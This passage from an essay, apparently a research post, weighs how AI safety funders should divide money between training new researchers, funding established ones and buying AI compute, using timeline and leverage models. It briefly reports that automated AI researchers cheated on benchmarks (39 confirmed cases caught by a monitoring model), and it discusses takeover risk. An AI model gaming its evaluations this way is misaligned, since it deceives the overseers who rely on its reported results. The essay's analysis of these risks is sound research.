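
The reader agreed that five years of training was unnecessary but thought some minimum was still needed. The reader expected new researchers to manage groups of AI agents, and expected that an agent would soon be able to do that job as well as anyone who lacks basic knowledge of AI safety.

Another reply was that research accounts for very little of what people in AI safety achieve. Its author thought they do more good by helping others understand the risks, or by building tools that help governments and companies coordinate. The reader conceded that the argument about falling behind applies much less to policy and communications, but expected people who can't contribute to research to have trouble finding mentors. MATS's interviews partly support the reply. Employers want governance staff who know how government works, which people learn largely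 through placements and contacts, and they expect skill in dealing with people to become more important. The reply is a good argument for training people to do work other than research. It doesn't support research fellowships, and it weakens the case for grants to established researchers just as much, since its author thinks most current alignment research is useless.

A third argument for training is that somebody has to direct AI researchers and check their work. Epoch's results support this, because a competent person would have spotted GPT-6 Astra's faulty experiment and models preferred their own output to better human work. Chen and colleagues' results support it less, because human direction made no difference to the scores and AI did most of the checking. One Claude model scanned every run for cheating and another reviewed the suspicious ones in full, confirming 39 cases among 1,601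 methods. People seem to be needed most where no benchmark exists, and a beginner who accepts AI's code uncritically is unlikely to be much help there. The argument is therefore a reason to keep training promising people until they can judge research for themselves, but only a weak reason to offer short courses in running experiments.

Automation could also remove the work through which people acquire that judgement. A MATS fellow's stipend is about $37 an hour, while Chen and colleagues' automated researchers cost about $4 an hour to run, excluding the graphics processors (GPUs) that train the models. A mentor who mainly wants help with experiments will increasingly choose the AI. Mentors now give their time partly in return for that help, so funders may have to pay them to keep teaching.

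### The threat to established researchers

Established researchers face the same automation dates, but they can already do useful work. In the earlier example, a two-year grant to someone who only runs experiments falls entirely within the three-year window. A five-year grant would pay for two years of work that AI could do more cheaply. A funder can limit this risk by making shorter grants and renewing them if the work is still worth doing. It can't limit the risk of a trainee's first two years this way, because it has to pay for both years before the trainee produces anything useful.

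Seniority alone offers little protection against competition from AI. The people whose ideas lost to Chen and colleagues' system had all written a paper on at least one of the failures it addressed, and TasteVal's experts came from some of the leading laboratories. Chen and colleagues note that the best alignment researchers, with more time and resources, might have done better. An experienced scientist whose main skill is improving a known score is probably more exposed than a younger one who is good at noticing problems nobody has thought to measure. A funder comparing two applicants may therefore learn more from an account of how each chose their last few projects than from a list of publications.

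### Computing as a third use of the money

A funder can also pay for AI to do the research instead of funding new or established researchers. Five automated researchers working for 48 hours at $4 an hour each cost $960, less than the $1,200 that Chen and colleagues would have paid one person for eight hours. An established researcher's annual salary of $200,000 would pay for 50,000 hours, or almost six years of non-stop work by one AI. These figures leave out the GPUs, which could cost far more than the AI itself when the experiments involve large models.

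Computing produces research almost as soon as a funder buys it, and the funder can stop buying it at any time. A funder who waits a year will also get a better AI researcher for the same money, whereas delaying a training grant by a year only produces the graduate a year later. The risk of waiting is that transformative AI arrives before the funder has spent the money.

More AI labour is useful only if there is enough computing power to run the experiments. Some economists expect a shortage of computing power to hold research back severely. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks Anthropic's experience rules out the strongest version of that view, because extra labour has already roughly doubled the company's pace without hitting such a limit. The limit could still appear later, although Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that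 METR found no bottleneck or steep fall in returns that would stop a further speed-up. But Anthropic has enormous computing power. A university group or small non-profit would run short much sooner, so it might gain more from GPUs than from more AI researchers.

A charity's money may also add little to what AI companies would do anyway. In another of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated safety audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Outsiders cannot run such experiments on Anthropic's unreleased models. Charities can add more by funding work on open models and on failures that the companies neglect.

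Those failures often lack benchmarks, which the automated researchers need to measure their progress. They need more than one, since methods that Chen and colleagues' system developed against a single test failed to generalise. For now, people have to design the benchmarks, because METR found no use for any of the evaluations that AI designed. Paying an established researcher for six months to build several tests for a neglected failure would cost about $100,000. Twenty full runs of the automated researchers against those tests would add less than $20,000, plus the cost of GPUs. On a project like this, with small models, most of the money would still go to the researcher who designs the tests.

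## Dividing a budget between early and late arrival

A funder that has compared one trainee with one researcher still has to decide how much of its budget each kind of work should get. That depends on which arrival dates it is preparing for and which work would lose the most value if delayed.

Toby Ord took up the second point in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), long before he wrote *Broad Timelines*. He described five ways in which the value of work depends on when people do it. Only one, nearsightedness, is a reason to wait. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may learn afterwards that another risk was greater, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Had they waited until the danger was closer, they would have had a better idea of what to work on.

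The other four are reasons to start early. Course setting means finding out that a field is heading the wrong way and correcting it, which is more useful the sooner it happens. Self-improvement includes education, and a degree is useful for longer when earned at the start of a career than in the middle. Growth covers investment, fundraising and recruiting. Ord thought an extra hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of work later, though growing too fast might change a movement's values or raise its risk of collapse. Serial depth matters when research has stages that must be done in order. Ord was least sure of this effect, because examples from business suggested that a head start of a couple of years was enough.

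Self-improvement and growth are direct reasons to train people early. Nearsightedness is also a reason to prefer training to early research, because a trained person can move to whichever problem turns out to matter. Serial depth is mainly a reason to begin the research itself, so it supports funding established researchers at least as much as training students. Course setting favours neither, and is a reason to fund work on strategy.

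Ord guessed that specific research done in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, while work on growth or course setting might be worth ten times as much. These guesses assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He advised favouring growth, self-improvement and course setting for the next decade, then turning to specific research. That decade ended in 2024, so even someone who accepted the whole argument should have expected the balance to move towards specific research by now.

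### How much more early work counts

Leverage is how much difference a given effort makes if transformative AI arrives at a particular time. To decide how much weight an arrival date deserves, a funder can multiply the leverage for that date by the probability of that date. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, a January 2026 research note by Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, is the most detailed attempt to estimate leverage. It compares three scenarios, in which AI research and development becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

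People who concentrate on early arrival usually argue that few others are preparing for it and that AI is more likely to take over if it arrives early. MacAskill and Taylor accept both points but add that preventing a takeover is worth more if a good future follows. Each estimated the value of a future without a takeover by multiplying four probabilities: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that the world avoids other catastrophes, that enough of the people in charge have good values, and that those people reach a good outcome through reflection and bargaining. In the table, 1 stands for the best achievable future.

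| Estimate by | Automation by 2027 | By 2035 | By 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| MacAskill | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one by Taylor's figures, and 54% more by MacAskill's. The note rounds this range to 30–50%. The 2027 figure is lower mainly because rapid change makes it easier for a few people to seize power. The 2045 figure is also lower, mainly because China is more likely to lead.

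Assuming the two dates are equally likely, a researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that people who know the field well and can start immediately meet this condition. They think funders should give more weight to dates nearer 2035, because a field with a year or two left could not usefully spend tens of billions of dollars. For work that improves the future in ways other than preventing a takeover, they tentatively favour 2045.

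MacAskill and Taylor stress that all these numbers are very rough. They call several of their inputs "illegible guesses", and say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have put the highest value on short timelines. Their estimates for 2027 differ almost fivefold, mostly because Taylor gives a 57% chance that enough decision-makers have good values and MacAskill gives 16%. Taylor's four inputs for 2045 multiply to 0.16, not 0.14. MacAskill and Taylor consider the general idea, that the calculation should include the value of the future, more important than any of the figures.

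MacAskill and Taylor's advice to funders also depends on how much money a funder has and what it can buy. A donor with billions will struggle to spend them by 2027, but a charity that can hire one good researcher next month is buying the work they think has the most leverage if AI arrives early. They also expect that, if the transition is later and slower, funders could hire large numbers of AI researchers under human control. That is a reason to save money, but it supports training people only to the extent that they are needed to direct those AI researchers.

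A longer wait would also give the field time to grow. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage?*, a copy of the note on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives past growth rates for the movement that supplies much of the field's money. The number of people grew by 10–20% a year from 2015 to 2020, and committed funds grew by 24% a year from 2015 to 2021, excluding money from the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Eight more years at those rates would multiply the people by two to four and the money by more than five. If money outgrows people, a funder preparing for 2035 has a good reason to train more people.

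The opposite view of leverage appears in *Timelines to what?* (2026), a post in a Coefficient Giving newsletter. It compares taking a policy job now with first spending 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree, which would make each later year of work 40% more valuable until 2036. The post uses the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates that, weighted by importance, 15% of the most important decisions about AI will be made before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and 40% later. The degree then gains 40% of 45 points, or 18, and loses the 15 points from before 2029, so it is worth taking. But if work before 2029 has three times the leverage, the loss rises to 45 points and the degree is a bad choice.

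The threefold weight comes from answers to a somewhat different question in a 2024 staff survey, and the post says the figure may be totally wrong. However, the degree is a loss at any weight above 1.2. If the degree kept its value after 2036, and work after that year counted as much as work just before it, the threshold would be about 2.3. A small disagreement about the weight can therefore reverse a decision about a two-year course, and longer courses take up even more of the early years.

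In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney finds the reasons for acting on early arrival slightly stronger and suggests focusing on the 30th percentile, the date by which there is a 30% chance that transformative AI has arrived. Delaney recognises that in theory people should weigh every date by its likelihood. In the earlier example with even odds on a fast and a slow path, the 30th percentile is 1.5 years away and the median is 3.6. A funder who planned only for the 30th percentile would fund no doctorates.

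### Early work now and the rest later

One argument that a funder should pay for urgent work first seems to make estimates of leverage unnecessary. If transformative AI is coming soon, people must do the work for that case now, but if it isn't, they will have time later to do the work for a late arrival.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, quantified a similar argument. Many people will be able to work on risks that arrive late, but only people working today can work on early ones, so each person working on early risks contributes a larger share of the total effort. Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in the 50 years after that. By their median estimates, early arrival was only 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, but work on it would be 1.5 times as well targeted,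 and they expected the late problem to receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying the three figures gives extra work on early arrival 3.3 times the value of extra work on late arrival.

That calculation assumes that work done today has no effect on how much work others do later. When Cotton-Barratt instead assumed that early work attracts more work and that the effect compounds, work on late arrival was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early arrival. Replacing one colleague's guesses with another's could reverse the conclusion. Few people would now call early arrival only a fifth as likely as late arrival. If the two were equally likely and the other estimates stayed the same, work on early arrival would be more valuable under both assumptions. But the other estimates would have changed too, since far more people now work on the early problem.

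The main objection is that training takes years, and later spending cannot make up for a late start. A funder that decides in 2032 that the field needs more experienced researchers can offer higher salaries, but it cannot hire people who were not trained in 2027. Delaney makes an exception for the same reason, noting that some long-term plans, such as building a community, need several consecutive years and cannot be rushed at the end.

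The amount of work lost by waiting depends on how late a late arrival is. The table uses the output profile given earlier for a doctorate on a safety topic, including the one-year wait before it begins. It measures work in years of the graduate's full output.

| AI arrives in | Work if the funder commits now | Work if it waits two years | Share lost by waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 years | 2.75 | 1.25 | 55% |
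| 10 years | 5.75 | 3.75 | 35% |
| 15 years | 10.75 | 8.75 | 19% |

Delaying a student's training by two years still leaves plenty of time for it if transformative AI is far away, but if it arrives in the early 2030s, the delay prevents most of the work the student could have done before then.

Suppose a funder has $600,000 now and will have another $600,000 in two years. One sum will pay for a doctorate and the other for three years of work by established researchers. Someone else will pay the graduate's later salary. If transformative AI arrives in two years, the funder gets three years of work by funding research first and none by funding training first. If it arrives in 15 years, funding research first yields 11.75 years of work, compared with 13.75 for training first. The funder should pay for research first if the chance of early arrival is above 40%, or above 31% if work counts 1.5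 times as much when AI arrives early.

Many funders would put the chance above those thresholds, so the argument is somewhat persuasive as a rule about what to pay for first. But a funder who follows it must pay for the training when the two years are up. Transformative AI may well still seem two years away in 2028, and a funder who postpones training whenever that happens will never fund it.

### Models of building capacity and using it

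*The optimal timing of spending on AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) was one of the first attempts to calculate a whole spending schedule, and is now mainly of historical interest. Cook and Corlouer modelled a single funder who controlled all the money for AI safety and could buy research or influence over AI developers. The chance of success followed an S-shaped curve, so extra preparation helped little at first, then a lot, then little again. The best plan was to spend between 5% and 35% of the money each year, depending on the median arrival date and the difficulty of making AI safe, while the field was spending at most 3%.

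Cook and Corlouer's alternative model is closer to the choice between training and research. A group in this model has a stock of capacity, including people, skills, trust and some kinds of knowledge. It can let this stock grow, by 40% a year at first and eventually by 20%, or use some of it up on direct work, which they call "crunching". They assumed that direct work loses its value quickly, with only 37% of it still useful after two years.

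The group should use 5–10% of its capacity each year if the median arrival date is 2030, and no more than about 3% if it is 2040 or 2050. In every case the heaviest use came after the most likely arrival date, because for some time after that date capacity grew faster than the probability of arrival fell.

This patience depends partly on a curve that gives transformative AI almost no chance of arriving in the first few years. Cook and Corlouer acknowledge that giving those years more weight would mean more direct work at the start. The model also assumes that direct work uses up capacity. An established researcher who spends a year on safety research is still a researcher afterwards, and probably a better one, so the model overstates how much capacity is lost.

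In a simpler model, a funder decides once a decade how much to spend on safety research and how much to invest, without knowing how much research will be enough. If the median arrival date is 2050, recommended spending peaks at about 3% of capital a year. If the median is only ten years away, recommended spending is 5% a year in the first decade. In both models, the funder should spend faster when AI is likely to arrive sooner, but the rate in the simpler one never exceeds 5%, partly because money left over once AI is safe also counts as valuable.

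The simpler model produces an extreme plan when the resource is labour instead of money. If the field has 1% of the labour it needs and can grow by 20% a year, the best plan is to do nothing but recruit until 2050. The field would take 25 years to become large enough and would have only about 6% of the labour it needs after ten, so the plan does nothing about early arrival. Changing only the arrival date won't fix this, so a funder who thinks a small field can still reduce the risk should reject the model's assumption that it can't.

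The inputs to Cook and Corlouer's models are out of date. More than half of the wealth they attributed to the effective altruism community belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed the following month. Cook also chose the values of some 40 parameters after thinking about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". The models' comparison between two rates is still useful. If returns don't diminish and the yearly chance of arrival is constant, a group should keep building capacity for as long as the yearly growth rate of that capacity exceeds the chance of arrival. Growth of 20% a year is enough if the chance is 0.1 but not if it is 0.5.

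### A worked division

If each extra dollar does less good than the one before, a funder should usually split its money. Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields that contain many different problems, under which each doubling of resources adds about the same amount of progress. American drug approvals fit this law fairly well, since their number has grown roughly linearly while the resources spent on them have grown exponentially. The law works less well for very young and very mature fields.

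Suppose AI arrives either early, before new trainees can contribute, or late. Established research pays off in both cases and training only in the late one. Early work counts 1.5 times. This would be right if, for example, a researcher could reduce the risk of takeover twice as much with an early arrival, while the future was worth a third more with a late one (2 ÷ 1.33 = 1.5). If p is the chance of early arrival and T is the share of the budget that goes to training, the funder should choose T to maximise:

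[1.5p + (1 − p)] × log(1 − T) + (1 − p) × log(T)

The best split divides the budget in proportion to the weights on the two logarithms, so training's share is T = (1 − p) / (2 − 0.5p). With a 40% chance of early arrival, research has a weight of 1.2 and training 0.6, so training gets a third of the budget. With a 70% chance, the weights are 1.35 and 0.3, and training gets 18%.

The next table compares this with two other assumptions about returns. Under square-root returns, which diminish more slowly, doubling the money gives 1.41 times the benefit. Cotton-Barratt cites a study that measured progress by the number of first-rate contributors and found roughly this pattern in young fields.

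| Chance of early arrival | Training share, logarithmic returns | Square-root returns | Linear returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 35% | 0% |
| 40% | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| 70% | 18% | 5% | 0% |
| 90% | 6% | 0.5% | 0% |

If returns are linear, the last dollar does as much good as the first, so the whole budget goes to one option. Here that option is research, which pays off whether transformative AI arrives early or late. At a 40% chance of early arrival, all the money would go to training instead if a dollar of training produced more than twice as much as a dollar of research in the late case. At a 70% chance, training would have to produce 4.5 times as much.

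The logarithm, on the other hand, never gives training a share of zero. It falls without limit as spending approaches zero, so the first dollar of training always seems worth more than the last dollar of research. Even with a 99% chance of early arrival, training gets 0.7% of the budget. This isn't evidence that training deserves some money, because the formula would give a share to any activity with any chance of being useful.

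The formula also ignores what training costs. If a doctorate doubles in price, the benefit of any training budget falls by the same fixed amount, log 2, and the best share stays where it was. Both problems arise because the formula treats training and research as separate goods, although training matters here for the research it leads to. The alternative is to add up all the research done in the late case and then take the logarithm:

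1.5p × log(1 − T) + (1 − p) × log(1 − T + kT)

Here k is the amount of research that a dollar of training yields in the late case, divided by the amount that a dollar spent on established researchers yields. The table assumes that late means 15 years from now, that other employers pay the trainees' later salaries, and that an established researcher costs $200,000 a year.

| Training | k | Share at a 40% chance of early arrival | Share at a 70% chance |
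|---|---|---|---|
| $60,000 fellowship that brings someone in six months early | 1.7 | 0% | 0% |
| $600,000 doctorate on a safety topic | 3.6 | 31% | 0% |
| $60,000 fellowship that creates a whole career | 46 | 49% | 20% |

In this version, the share of the budget that should go to training depends on what the money buys, and it can be zero. Doctorates should get almost a third of the budget if the chance of early arrival is 40%, and none if it is 70%. Fellowships should get a large share if they create careers, but nothing if they only speed them up. If the funder must also pay the trainees' later salaries, k falls below one and training should get nothing at either probability, unless the trainees become better researchers than the funder could otherwise hire.

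### Other funders' money

These shares are targets for the field's total spending. Suppose the right share for training is a third, one funder has $10 million, and all the others spend $90 million. The target for training is then about $33 million. If the others already spend $30 million on it, the funder should add about $3 million. If they spend $20 million, it should put its whole budget into training, and if they spend $35 million, it should put in nothing. A small funder can therefore be right to back only one kind of work, even when the field should split its money.

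Coefficient Giving largely sets the balance in AI safety funding. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a list of the field's funders, shows no more than $6 million a year each for Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund, a small fraction of what Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gives away. A small donor can therefore barely change the total spent on training, but it can still find people Coefficient Giving has missed. Coefficient Giving has quite possibly missed some, because it finds most of its grants through its own research.

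The balance of opportunities may also be shifting toward technical research. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* was written by a grantmaker who joined the capacity-building team after judging it several times as effective as the team that funds technical research. The grantmaker still considers capacity-building underrated, but thinks the opportunities in technical research look significantly better than they did in 2021.

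Anthropic's share sale could change the totals much more. According to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until next spring. Nobody knows how much will go to AI safety, and groups working on other causes, such as global health and animal welfare, also hope to receive some of the money. Kumar Garg, who runs an organisation that matches donors with scientific projects, warned that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

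If a large part of the money reaches AI safety, donors will find it easiest to spend it on salaries, which would bid up the pay of people already in the field. A funder that expects this should put more into training before the money arrives. If the new donors seem likely to pay for fellowships, the funder should instead support the senior people who can supervise the fellows.

Donors who plan to pay for training by selling shares in AI companies also risk losing the money if transformative AI arrives late, which is when training is most useful. MacAskill and Taylor point out that such investments do best if it arrives early, and that a slump in AI is more likely if it arrives late. Selling enough shares now to cover several years of stipends would remove that risk.

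### Yearly reviews and staged grants

A funder can revise its division as forecasts change. In the example with even odds on the fast and slow paths, transformative AI has a 57% chance of arriving within five years. If arrival within five years counts as early, the first formula gives training 25% of the budget. Training's share should rise to 29% after a year without transformative AI, and to 32% after two. Strong evidence of early arrival, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, might raise the chance of early arrival to 80% and cut training's share to 12.5%.

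Small errors in dividing the budget make little difference. If a funder divides its money for a 40% chance of early arrival and the true chance is 50%, the error is equivalent to losing 0.5% of the budget. If the true chance is 70%, it is equivalent to losing about 6%. Cook and Corlouer likewise found that the best schedule was usually only 5–15% better than spending what the investments earned.

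One review a year is therefore probably enough, and a funder has little reason to react to every new forecast. *Enough about AI timelines* criticises people who drop projects that might peak in 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that turns out to be worse. A funder could make the same mistake by cancelling a good fellowship programme after one alarming benchmark result. Changing the number of new places does less harm than breaking promises to people who have already started.

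Staged grants let a funder commit less money at once. A funder could pay for 20 fellowships at $60,000 each and then offer doctorates to the best five fellows, instead of paying for 20 doctorates at a cost of $12 million. The total would be $4.2 million, and the funder would commit $3 million of it a year later, after seeing how the fellows worked and what had happened in AI. In the even-odds example, there is a 22% chance that transformative AI arrives within that year, in which case the fellows will at least have done some research. The five who go on to a doctorate would start it a year later than if they had been funded directly.

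The best time to decide whether to keep funding a student is between stages of training, because good students may turn down a stipend that could stop halfway through one. A funder could guarantee each stage in full, review its forecast before offering the next one, and give established researchers two-year grants that it expects to renew.

A funder could also keep some money in reserve in case there is a clear warning that transformative AI is about to arrive. Cook and Corlouer found that such a warning greatly improved the outcome in their model, even if funders could spend only a tenth of their money in the six months that remained. But they expected money to buy very little extra research by then, and assumed that doubling the research budget would speed up progress by less than 4%. A reserve would be more useful if particular students and researchers had already agreed with the funder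 to move to urgent work when the warning came.
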